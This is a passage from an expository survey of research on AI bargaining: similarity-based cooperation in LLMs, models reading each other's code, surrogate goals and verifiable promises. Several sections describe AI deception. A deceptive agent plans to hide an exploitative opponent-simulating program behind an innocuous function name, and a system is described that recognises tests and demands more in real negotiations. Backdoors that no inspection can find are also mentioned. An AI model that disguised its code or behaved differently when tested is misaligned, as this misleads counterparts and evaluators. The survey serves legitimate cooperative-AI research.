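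Agents can also fail to learn cooperation when they see more than a score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues report that Hutter found this failure in 2020 among programs that could read each other in full. Learners in that setting did cooperate if they accounted for how their own changes would affect the other side's learning.

A similarity score can provide information about a counterfactual. In the neural-network experiments, the score compared how the two networks would act across a range of possible scores, most of which never came up in play. If Bill knows his own program and learns that Rose's is very similar, he can infer that hers would respond to a defector roughly as his would. He doesn't need to read her program, but someone he trusts has to compute the score from both programs.

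### Language models that believe they are alike

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models similarity scores from 0% to 100% in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model made ten decisions at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at a score of 0% and switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every score.

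The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff, so the cooperation doesn't seem to come from kindness towards similar models. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues build an equilibrium concept on this idea, in which a player who considers abandoning a shared strategy assumes that the other will abandon it too with probability b. With the payoffs used for Bill and Rose, defecting from mutual cooperation would earn 4 − 3b, which is no more than the 3 earned by cooperating if b is at least one third.

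The formula is the same as for translucent players, but Bill reasons differently. He treats his own choice as evidence about Rose's and doesn't expect her to find out about his change of plan. Decision theorists who consider only what an action causes reject this argument, and GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason as they do.

A score justifies cooperation only if it helps a player predict how the other will act. When Kundu and colleagues told models which test the scores came from, the choice of test made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score measured agreement between random coin tosses or dice rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored these random scores, but when the score was 100%, one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two thirds of the time. Anyone who could give such a model a false score could exploit it.

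Kundu and colleagues also calculated similarity scores from the models' real answers to test questions. With a payoff of 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation, pairs of models averaged 1.73 when the score was based on their agreement on moral questions, but only 1.02 when it was based on very hard expert questions, on which their answers differed widely. When the models read each other's answers and explanations to the expert questions and judged the similarity themselves, they saw themselves as much more alike than their answers were, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

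Kundu and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln, who told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether the models expected the other player to reason as they did, not on whether the other player was the same model.

### Language models that read programs

Language models can also read a counterpart's code, which brings them closer to the players of a program game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, using 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked the models to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated, and ran the programs to find the correct answers.

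The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time with the original code and 84.2% of the time after an automatic tool replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models were less accurate on the 85 programs that made random choices. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

If the errors were random, 84% would be more than enough for the conditional programs described earlier, which need 60%. But nobody wrote the 239 programs to mislead a reader, and a counterpart with something to gain might write one that does. The question was also an easy counterfactual, since always-cooperate ignores its input and running the code gives the answer. The test doesn't show whether a model could predict how a program would treat a defector, or another program that reads it.

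Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other in two games. One was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The other was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Each contest had ten stages, and at each stage the agents wrote new programs after seeing their opponent's previous one. The programs could also read each other's current code while they played. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, some to maximise it cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped.

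All three kinds of agent generally scored best against the cooperative ones. The deceptive and purely score-maximising agents moderately exploited the cooperative agents, but the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population of the three types. Fully cooperative and fully deceptive populations were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the score-maximising agents took over in the Coin Game.

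The programs examined their opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and relied on the history of play, much like tit for tat. Reciprocity can support cooperation over ten rounds without code-reading, so these results don't isolate the effect of readable programs. The agents still adapted between stages, and only 9.9% of their later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

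In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent planned a program that its opponent could read in full and still misunderstand. The program would simulate the opponent's next move and choose the most profitable reply. To make the program look harmless, the agent planned to hide this behind a function called "naive_greedy_move" and reuse parts of the opponent's own code.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* reports experiments in which o4-mini read another player's program, wrote a reply to it, and improved the reply after seeing the results. In three games where both players always receive the same payoff, the pairs quickly found the best outcome. One of these games gives each player 11 for the best pair of actions but -30 for some mismatches. In a harder task, where two agents had to meet on a grid to collect food, performance was unstable and fell in the later stages.

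These players had no reason to exploit each other, because their payoffs were the same or their task was fully cooperative. The language model read the counterpart's code while writing each program, but the finished program didn't read it. The experiments show that a model can use another program's code to coordinate with it, but they don't test conditional commitments.

### Why testing falls short

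If Bill can't read Rose's program, he can still test it. Suppose he runs it on 300 inputs drawn at random from those it will encounter in use, and it cooperates every time. If it defected on 1% of such inputs, it would have had less than a 5% chance of passing this test. But a program that defects on one input in a million would pass 99.97% of the time.

Random sampling works even less well for counterfactual responses. Bill wants to know how Rose's program would treat commitments he might have made but didn't. Nobody can say how often each would come up, so there is no obvious way to draw a fair sample. Rose can also put the exceptions where Bill is unlikely to look.

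Duclaux and colleagues describe testing as a case of partial transparency. If Bill sees only how Rose's program behaves on his test inputs, she can change its behaviour on every other input without his noticing. Tests can deter her only if her program can't distinguish them from the real interaction.

In a program game, Bill can meet this condition when he checks how r responds to his own program b. He runs r on exactly the text it will read later, so if r doesn't randomise, it must give the same answer. An AI system in a real negotiation has much more information, such as the wording of a request, the tools available or the size of the stakes. If Rose's system uses such clues to recognise a test, it can demand 50 during the test and 80 in the real negotiation.

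Looking inside the system may not solve the problem either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient method can find some kinds of hidden conditional behaviour in a trained model, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Bill therefore can't assume that a model is safe just because a thorough search found nothing. The result doesn't mean that most models contain such behaviour, or that inspection never finds it.

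Bill can sometimes avoid the search by restricting the model's inputs. Under Algorithm 1, for example, Rose's default program never receives his offer of a fallback, so the program can't respond to the offer even if it contains a neural network nobody understands. Bill then has to check only the short piece of code around the network.

He also needs to know that Rose's system really runs the code he has checked. A trusted mediator could confirm this, but Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that a mediator could take bribes to give a false report, because no single agent could prove the cheating.

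## Replacing the counterfactual check: changed goals and observable promises

Agents that can't reliably check how a counterpart would have behaved may still be able to cooperate by checking something simpler. One proposal is to give an AI agent a new goal and let it do all the bargaining, so others have to verify only the goal and the handover. Another is to rely on promises that leave visible evidence if broken.

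### Threats aimed at something harmless

A surrogate goal is a new goal that a principal gives to an agent or its successor so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the principal cares about. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, Alice comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Anyone who would have threatened to kill her unless she paid can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and they carry out the threat, she survives.

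*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses a more ordinary case. A rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about a business, and the owner tells an AI agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertising.

Suppose Bill owns the business and Rose is the rival. The advertising would cost him $500. Rose can demand $200, which she expects his agent to pay with probability 0.6, or $340, which she expects it to pay with probability 0.4. If the agent refuses, she always carries out her threat. Demanding $200 earns her

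0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = $80

on average, compared with $76 for demanding $340, so she demands $200. Bill loses 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 500 = $320 on average.

Now Bill gives his agent a surrogate goal, so that it treats Rose burning $99 and Rose spending $100 on advertising as equally bad. Rose does better by threatening to burn money, which costs her a dollar less than advertising whenever the agent refuses. Her average rises to $80.40. Bill's average loss falls to $120 because a refusal no longer costs him anything, though he may still have to pay her.

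The dollar matters because if the two threats cost Rose the same, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that making the agent a little less willing to give in to threats of advertising would also break the tie. But if Rose never notices the surrogate goal and threatens advertising anyway, the agent will respond differently from how Bill would have wanted.

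### Concession equivalence

DiGiovanni describes the required behaviour without referring to goals. A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against the original goal that costs the threatener α times as much to carry out. In the example, α is 100/99. If burning $50 had the same effect on the agent as $100 of advertising, α would be 2.

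Rose's demand should stay the same as long as α is close to 1. Her average earnings are:

| Rose's threat | She demands $200 | She demands $340 |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $100 on advertising | $80 | $76 |
| Burn $99 | $80.40 | $76.60 |
| Burn $50 | $100 | $106 |

Saving a dollar hardly affects the comparison between the two demands. But when Rose can threaten Bill's agent at half the cost, she does better to demand $340, for the same reason that a cheap fallback leads her to demand more of the pie. Bill then loses $136 on average, which is still far less than $320. But a high α can also attract threats that nobody would otherwise make. For example, if Rose expected the agent to pay $200 only 30% of the time, threatening to advertise would lose her $10 on average, while threatening to burn $50 would earn her $25.

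Bill might still choose a higher α if Rose doubts that the surrogate goal is genuine. Suppose an agent without the goal would never pay to stop her burning money. Rose would then have to be at least 99.8% sure the goal is genuine to prefer burning $99 to advertising, but only about 83% sure to prefer burning $50. DiGiovanni therefore suggests using α to compensate threateners for the risk that the goal is fake.

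Lowering the value of threats to Rose has its own danger. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns that threateners may punish people who adopt a surrogate goal, to discourage others from doing the same. They would aim the punishment at the original goal, since only that punishment could deter someone who hasn't yet adopted a surrogate.

### When the threatener knows more

Bill also has to choose the surrogate without knowing exactly how carrying out each threat would affect Rose. Burning money might embarrass her in front of her investors, for example, or the advertising might bring her customers. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this uncertainty. Only Rose knows θₒ, her payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θₛ, her payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate. If she trusts the surrogate goal, she threatens it whenever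 θₛ is greater than θₒ.

Let T be the harm that the original threat would do, and p the probability that Rose carries out a threat. The surrogate goal then saves Bill an average of

p × T × P(θₛ > θₒ).

It also weakens his bargaining position whenever it makes threats cheaper for her. Using the Nash bargaining solution, Baumann puts the average loss at

k × E[max(θₛ − θₒ, 0)] / 2,

where k, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is.

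In his example, both payoffs follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the surrogate's average is higher by μ. The table adds Bill's net gain for one set of values, with p at 0.1, T at 20 and k at 1:

| μ | Chance that Rose targets the surrogate | Bill's bargaining loss | Bill's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 | 0.46 |

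Bill does best here with a surrogate that Rose will ignore about a quarter of the time. If T were only 2, Bill would gain 0.10 and lose 0.28 by using the surrogate with μ at 0. Baumann concludes that no choice of μ makes the loss negligible while keeping deflection likely, but that the goal can still be worth adopting when the threatened harm is very large.

Rose may also be unsure how strongly the agent will respond to a surrogate threat. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (2019) considers a threatener who suffers badly if the target is almost immune and gains little from extra vulnerability. In that model, she prefers the surrogate only if its average vulnerability, minus half the variance, is higher than the same figure for the original goal. If she knows the original vulnerability exactly and the surrogate's has a variance of 4, Bill has to make the surrogate's average vulnerability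 more than 2 units higher than the original's. He could lose much of his bargaining power by doing so.

### The conjecture about full delegation

Concession equivalence doesn't by itself remove the counterfactual check. To verify the equivalence, Rose has to compare how Bill's agent responds to a threat of burning money with how it would have responded to a threat of advertising, even though she will make only one of the two threats.

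DiGiovanni asks whether a surrogate goal with full delegation could make this comparison unnecessary. Bill would hand a successor every decision that bears on the bargaining, including whether to make further commitments, and keep no power to interfere. Rose would then verify that the successor has the new goal and is in charge. Because the successor minds burned money as much as Bill minds the advertising, its own interests would stop it from bargaining harder just because a surrogate threat can't hurt Bill.

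This would make Rose's task much simpler, because she wouldn't have to predict the successor's response to any particular threat, or know how Bill would have bargained if she had ignored the surrogate goal. But DiGiovanni raises the idea as an open research question and offers no proof. Whether it works depends on how closely the successor's behaviour follows its goal, and on what Bill did before handing over control.

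### From a goal to behaviour

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models that have instructions to treat burned money like real harm respond to threats accordingly. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same. They then compared four methods for making a model respond to both in the same way:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one;
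- fine-tuning, or further training, to respond to surrogate threats as the original model responded to the matching ordinary threats;
- a three-step procedure in which one query detects a surrogate threat, another rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and a third responds to the rewritten version;
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning and one version of the three-step procedure worked about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so newer models may follow the prompt more closely. But lack of ability may not be the only problem. A model that recognises a surrogate threat also recognises that carrying it out won't hurt the user, and may therefore be less likely to give in. So the instruction "care about burned money" in an agent's prompt gives Rose poor evidence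 of how the agent will respond.

The three-step procedure avoids the problem by leaving the surrogate threat and any explanation of surrogate goals out of its final query. If the first two steps make no mistakes, the model must respond to a surrogate threat just as it would to the ordinary one. Algorithm 1 similarly protects demands by never showing the default program an offer to renegotiate. Rose would need to check that the queries are separate and that the detection and rewriting are reliable, since Bill could gain from a detector that misses surrogate threats. She wouldn't have to understand how the model decides whether to give in.

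This procedure also had the fewest side effects, because it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged when it detects no surrogate threat. The prompt and fine-tuning had strong side effects in some tests of some models. These results favour restricting what an agent sees over changing its goals. They are encouraging for surrogate threats in general, but they don't support the conjecture that verifying a goal is enough, because the agent in the three-step procedure doesn't have the new goal.

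Goals are also hard to observe. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that people learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does. For example, an agent that often goes out of its way to avoid death probably values survival. A good surrogate goal shouldn't make the agent waste resources in everyday life, so the agent's everyday behaviour gives no evidence of the goal. Using some resources on the goal would make it more credible. Baumann hopes that developers can build advanced AI systems whose goals are transparent to everyone, which the conjecture also requires.

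Rose also has to know that the goal will last. Once Alice cares about the platinum sphere, she has reason to hide this, since it invites threats. She may also want to remove the goal, or protect it with another surrogate goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this as an objection to surrogate goals, and Baumann replied that the agent could also be made to care about keeping its new goal. A commenter on Baumann's post suggested choosing an event that sometimes happens naturally, so that the agent has another reason to keep caring about it. But an agent that works to prevent natural occurrences spends resources on the surrogate goal, which Baumann wanted to avoid.

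### Who chose the delegate

Suppose Rose can verify that Bill's agent minds money being burned, will go on minding it, and has full control. She still doesn't know why he chose this agent.

Bill might have a choice between a yielding agent, which pays $200 with probability 0.6, and a firm agent, which pays with probability 0.3. If Rose can't tell them apart and demands $200 from both, his average losses are:

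| Bill's agent | Rose threatens advertising | Rose threatens to burn $99 |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding | $320 | $120 |
| Firm | $410 | $60 |

Bill prefers the yielding agent when there is no surrogate goal, but the firm one if he expects Rose to threaten the surrogate. Both agents have the right goal, and each is as likely to give in to a threat against the surrogate as to the original threat, so both pass any test of concession equivalence. But Rose loses $9.30 on average against the firm agent, whereas she would have earned $80 if surrogate goals did not exist.

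Bill's choice satisfies participation independence if he made it without knowing what Rose would threaten. It violates foreknowledge independence because he would have chosen the yielding agent if he had known that Rose would ignore the surrogate goal.

Vojtěch Kovařík, whom DiGiovanni cites in connection with foreknowledge independence, makes this his main objection to safe Pareto improvements. In his example, bandits demand a share of a merchant's goods, and the merchant's caravan can give in or resist. An agreement lets the bandits come unarmed, with the caravan responding to them as if they were armed. The merchant's payoff comes first:

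| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If caravans keep giving in, the agreement raises both sides' payoffs from 3 to 4. But the bandits do better unarmed whatever the caravan does, and once they come unarmed, the merchant does better telling the caravan to resist. In the only equilibrium, the merchant gets 9 and the bandits get −1.

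That might seem a good result, especially if the bandits become farmers, so Kovařík replaces them with rangers who keep the route free of monsters. If the rangers leave, the merchant gives up the route and gets 0, and the rangers get 1 from other work. Each originally got 3, so both are worse off. Nobody has to plan this, because toughness will spread by selection if merchants with tougher caravans earn more and expand.

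The merchant can keep a promise to treat armed and unarmed demands alike by resisting both. To protect the bandits, the merchant would have to promise to respond as caravans would have responded if every demand had been armed. Checking that promise still requires a counterfactual, because it depends on how merchants would behave without the agreement.

Oesterheld replied that he and others already knew of this condition, and that agents can often meet it. If an agent changes its own goals immediately, the new goals guide all its later decisions. Two parties could also send lawyers to negotiate, with a contract that pays each lawyer only according to the payoffs of the modified game. A client might beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would earn more by ignoring this. Oesterheld accepted that clients might hire more aggressive lawyers for the occasion, though they might also use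 their usual ones.

This last point suggests that Bill could offer his record with the agent as evidence. If he has used the same agent for years in disputes where no surrogate goal was available, he probably didn't choose it to take advantage of one. But this record helps less if he has always expected to adopt a surrogate goal one day.

### Commitments made before the new goal

Bill could also gain an advantage by making other commitments first. Suppose he binds his agent never to pay anyone, and only then gives it the surrogate goal. If Rose threatens to burn $99, the agent will refuse, and Bill will lose nothing. If she had been able to threaten only advertising, he would have risked $500 by making the same commitment.

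DiGiovanni explains why the order matters. If Bill sets the agent's demands first, he does so with no stake in the surrogate threats it will face. If he first adopts the surrogate goal and then delegates everything, the agent will mind the burned money as much as Bill would have minded the advertising when it considers committing never to pay. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives another reason to adopt the surrogate goal early. A commitment to ignore threats may provoke punishment, and if the surrogate goal is already in place, others will aim that punishment at the surrogate.

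Full delegation must therefore include deciding which commitments to make. Rose must verify that nothing Bill did earlier still binds the successor, and proving that no hidden commitment exists is generally harder than showing that a particular one does. A trusted register with reliable dates would help if every binding commitment had to appear in it.

Because surrogate goals require early action, developers could easily lose the option by accident. DiGiovanni imagines developers who, as a sensible precaution, forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed the humans who could approve the change, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception that would let the system adopt one without approval if it cannot reach any humans.

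### Why compare with the default?

Oesterheld has also described what he calls a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements. As DiGiovanni restates it, a safe Pareto improvement may beat the players' default strategies without beating the other strategies they could have chosen, which leaves unexplained why they should choose it.

Bill's options show the problem. If Rose can see in advance that his agent never pays, she makes no threat. Otherwise she threatens the surrogate if there is one, and demands $200 as before. Bill's average losses are:

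| Bill's agent | Rose sees its policy first | Rose threatens without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding, no surrogate goal | $320 | $320 |
| Yielding, surrogate goal | $120 | $120 |
| Never pays, no surrogate goal | $0 | $500 |
| Never pays, surrogate goal | $0 | $0 |

Both players are better off if the yielding agent has the surrogate goal than if it doesn't. But that doesn't give Bill a reason to keep the yielding agent when he could have one that never pays and also has a surrogate goal. With that agent, Bill would lose nothing in either case, and Rose would be worse off.

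The original theory has the same gap, because Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the modified game only with the true one, not with every other set of instructions. Even a fair alternative could be more attractive. If the players could predict their average payoffs from the default, they could agree on a lottery over efficient outcomes that gave each of them more. Oesterheld and Conitzer exclude this case by assuming that the players can't or won't make such predictions.

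A more general version of the theory drops the special role of the default. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) compare any two games using assumptions about how their outcomes correspond. This can show, for example, that a rescaled game of Chicken is safely better than the original. But many pairs still can't be ranked. For instance, deciding whether Chicken is better than giving both players $5 requires predicting how they will play Chicken.

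DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by improving every strategy. Bill can add renegotiation to whatever program he would have submitted, so no particular program has to count as the default. Oesterheld himself suggests "decision factorization", which means deciding on surrogate goals first and everything else afterwards. If Bill makes both decisions together, he picks the last row of the table. If a successor with the surrogate goal instead chooses whether to pay, it counts burned money as a $500 loss, so it faces the same risk as in the third row and may prefer to yield.

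Decision factorization explains why full delegation could work, but it doesn't give Bill a reason to delegate in this order. Rose has to give him one, for instance by refusing to threaten the surrogate unless he can show that he adopted it first.

### Promises that anyone can check afterwards

The other approach relies on observable promises, so nobody has to verify a goal. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study "ex post verifiable" commitments, meaning that the other players or an outsider can tell from what happens whether someone has broken them. They argue that showing that a representative really follows altered preferences takes a high degree of transparency. This may be unattainable when the people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions in their own heads, but those people can still promise to do things that others can see.

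#### Disarmament

The simplest such promise is a promise not to take certain actions, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament. In their example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract. Alice, a lawyer, can hide loopholes in the fine print, which always benefits her. Bob protects himself by insisting on a simple contract, although a more flexible one would be worth more. Each also makes a low, medium or high demand.

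Suppose Alice publicly promises to leave out loopholes, and her friends would think badly of her if she broke her word. Bob then has no reason to insist on a simple contract. If he accepts a flexible one, every combination of demands pays each of them 1 more than before. For example, two medium demands pay 5 each instead of 4, and clashing demands pay 2 each instead of 1. Since all payoffs rise equally, neither gains a new reason to ask for more. With the payoffs given, Bob is indifferent between the two types of contract once the loopholes are gone, so the guarantee requires him to prefer flexibility at least slightly.

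Bob only needs to read the contract for loopholes, and doesn't have to know what Alice would have demanded if he had refused to cooperate.

#### Token games

A token game lets players settle a dispute with moves that mean nothing in themselves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine two countries that dispute a seaway newly opened by melting ice. Each can claim only the disputed part or the whole seaway, including the other's territory, and can assert its claim by announcement or by sending its navy. Invading a country that claims only the disputed part brings international outrage, so by default neither country claims the whole seaway. This leaves a game of Chicken:

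| | Country 2 announces | Country 2 sends its navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 announces** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Country 1 sends its navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Each country may expect to win and get 5, and no agreement on a single plan can give both of them that much. They agree instead to write "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper and turn the papers over together. They then carry out a plan that depends on the two words, with these average payoffs:

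| | Country 2 writes "announce" | Country 2 writes "navy" |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 writes "announce"** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| **Country 1 writes "navy"** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

The plans use outcomes that the countries would not have reached by default. If both claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. To produce the payoffs of 5 and 2, the countries choose this outcome with probability 2/3 and the reverse with probability 1/3. If both write "navy", a coin toss decides between a real naval war, which gives each country −10, and two peaceful announcements, which give each country 2.

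Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so neither country has a new reason to be aggressive, as in the rescaled game of Chicken described earlier. If both countries choose in the token game as they would have chosen in the original, neither ends up worse off, because a winner's payoff stays at 5 and every other payoff rises.

To check whether the countries kept their agreement, an observer needs the two pieces of paper, the result of the random draw and the countries' actions, but doesn't need to know what either country would have done otherwise. Cryptography can replace the paper and supply a draw that neither side can control.

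The guarantee still assumes that players treat two games with the same structure alike. A government might be more reluctant to send real ships than to write a word on paper, for reasons the payoffs leave out. It would then write "navy" more often than it would have sent ships, and no one could detect this from records of the token game.

#### Making a breach too costly

Detecting a broken promise deters a party only if a penalty follows that outweighs the gain. In the seaway agreement, the random draw may assign one country to claim everything with its navy and the other to claim everything by announcement. The second country would get −1 if it complied, but it could get 10 by claiming only the disputed part and turning international opinion against the invader. Breaking the promise would gain it 11, so the expected penalty has to exceed 11. If only 80% of breaches are punished, the penalty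 itself has to exceed 13.75.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that reputation or legal contracts could supply penalties, and they consider ex post verifiability almost essential for any outside enforcement. A court can't easily punish someone for what they would have done. The penalty must also still be collectable after the breach, which is doubtful if breaking the promise makes one side powerful enough to ignore the court.

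The countries must also be unable to release each other from what they wrote. If both write "navy" and the coin toss requires them to fight, both would rather announce instead. If they know beforehand that they will always do so, each gets 2 instead of −4 when both write "navy", and writing "navy" is never worse than writing "announce". The token game keeps demands the same only because a real war remains possible.

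#### Promises that depend on the default

In a third kind of promise, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call default remapping, players commit to act according to some function of what they would have done by default. If every player can credibly reveal their default, the group can agree to replace any bad default outcome with a better one and leave the rest unchanged.

One player can sometimes do this alone. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, player 1 has two default actions and promises to replace each with a particular alternative. The other player then responds differently too, and the four possible payoff pairs change as follows:

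| Default payoffs | Payoffs after the promise |
|---|---|
| 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

Player 2's payoffs all rise by 1, so player 2's incentives are unchanged. Player 1's payoffs rise by different amounts, which would normally affect player 1's choice, but the default is supposed to have settled that choice already.

That supposition again requires a check on hypothetical behaviour. Disarmament and token games need evidence only of what players actually do. With default remapping, an observer can see whether an action matches the default a player revealed, but not whether the player would have acted on that default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge that revealing a default credibly is a strong requirement. They suggest that it could be met by a player who everyone knows will copy a public figure or follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. Somebody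 else then determines the default, provided the player didn't choose the adviser with the remapping in mind.

### Finding a suitable promise

Players also have to find a promise that helps, which can be hard in a large game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld classify this difficulty in standard computer science terms. A polynomial-time method remains practical, at least in principle, as the game grows. Nobody knows such a method for NP-hard problems, which include the NP-complete ones. Graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels, probably lies between the two in difficulty.

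| What the players want to know | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does a particular disarmament give a safe Pareto improvement? | As hard as graph isomorphism |
| Does any disarmament give one? | NP-complete |
| Does any token game give one, if its results can be lotteries? | Polynomial time |
| Does any token game give one, if its results must be single outcomes? | Polynomial time for any fixed number of players |
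| Can one player's default remapping give one? | NP-hard |
| Can default remapping by all players give one? | Polynomial time |

These are worst-case results, so players may still find a good promise easily in a small or familiar game. The conditions under which a good promise exists matter more for Bill and Rose. In a two-player game, a token game that allows lotteries can always help if every outcome that might occur by default could be improved for both players. Rescaling the payoffs can't help if two or more different payoff pairs are already efficient.

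A token game helps in the seaway dispute because none of the default outcomes there are efficient. Bill and Rose's dispute over the pie has two efficient default outcomes, the 50–50 and 20–80 splits, so, as before, rescaling can't make their war milder.

Default remapping by both players can work, because it needs only one possible outcome that leaves room for improvement. Rose and Bill could agree to replace war with a fallback worth 0 to each. But if Rose can choose which default to reveal, she will reveal a demand for 80 instead of 50, just as she did when Bill offered her an unconditional fallback. In their case, the promise that can help depends on knowing what Rose would otherwise have done.

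### How the routes compare

The table sets these methods beside the renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues, which rely on readable code:

| Route | What the counterpart verifies | When | What it still has to assume | How exploitation could happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renegotiation program | The form of the program and its default demands | Before the programs act | The owner didn't choose the default in expectation of a fallback | The owner submits a default that demands more from everyone |
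| Surrogate goal with full delegation | The goal, its permanence and the handover | Before making a threat | The goal determines behaviour, and its prospect didn't affect earlier choices | The owner picks a firmer agent or binds it before changing its goal |
| Disarmament | That nobody takes a forbidden action | During or after play | Players treat games with the same structure alike, and penalties deter | A player breaks the promise when this pays more than the penalty costs |
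| Token game | The token moves, the random draw and the resulting actions | After the token moves | The same as for disarmament | A player breaks the promise, or makes bolder moves with tokens than in reality |
| Default remapping | The revealed default and the action it requires | Once the player reveals the default and acts | The player would really have followed the default | A player reveals a more aggressive default |
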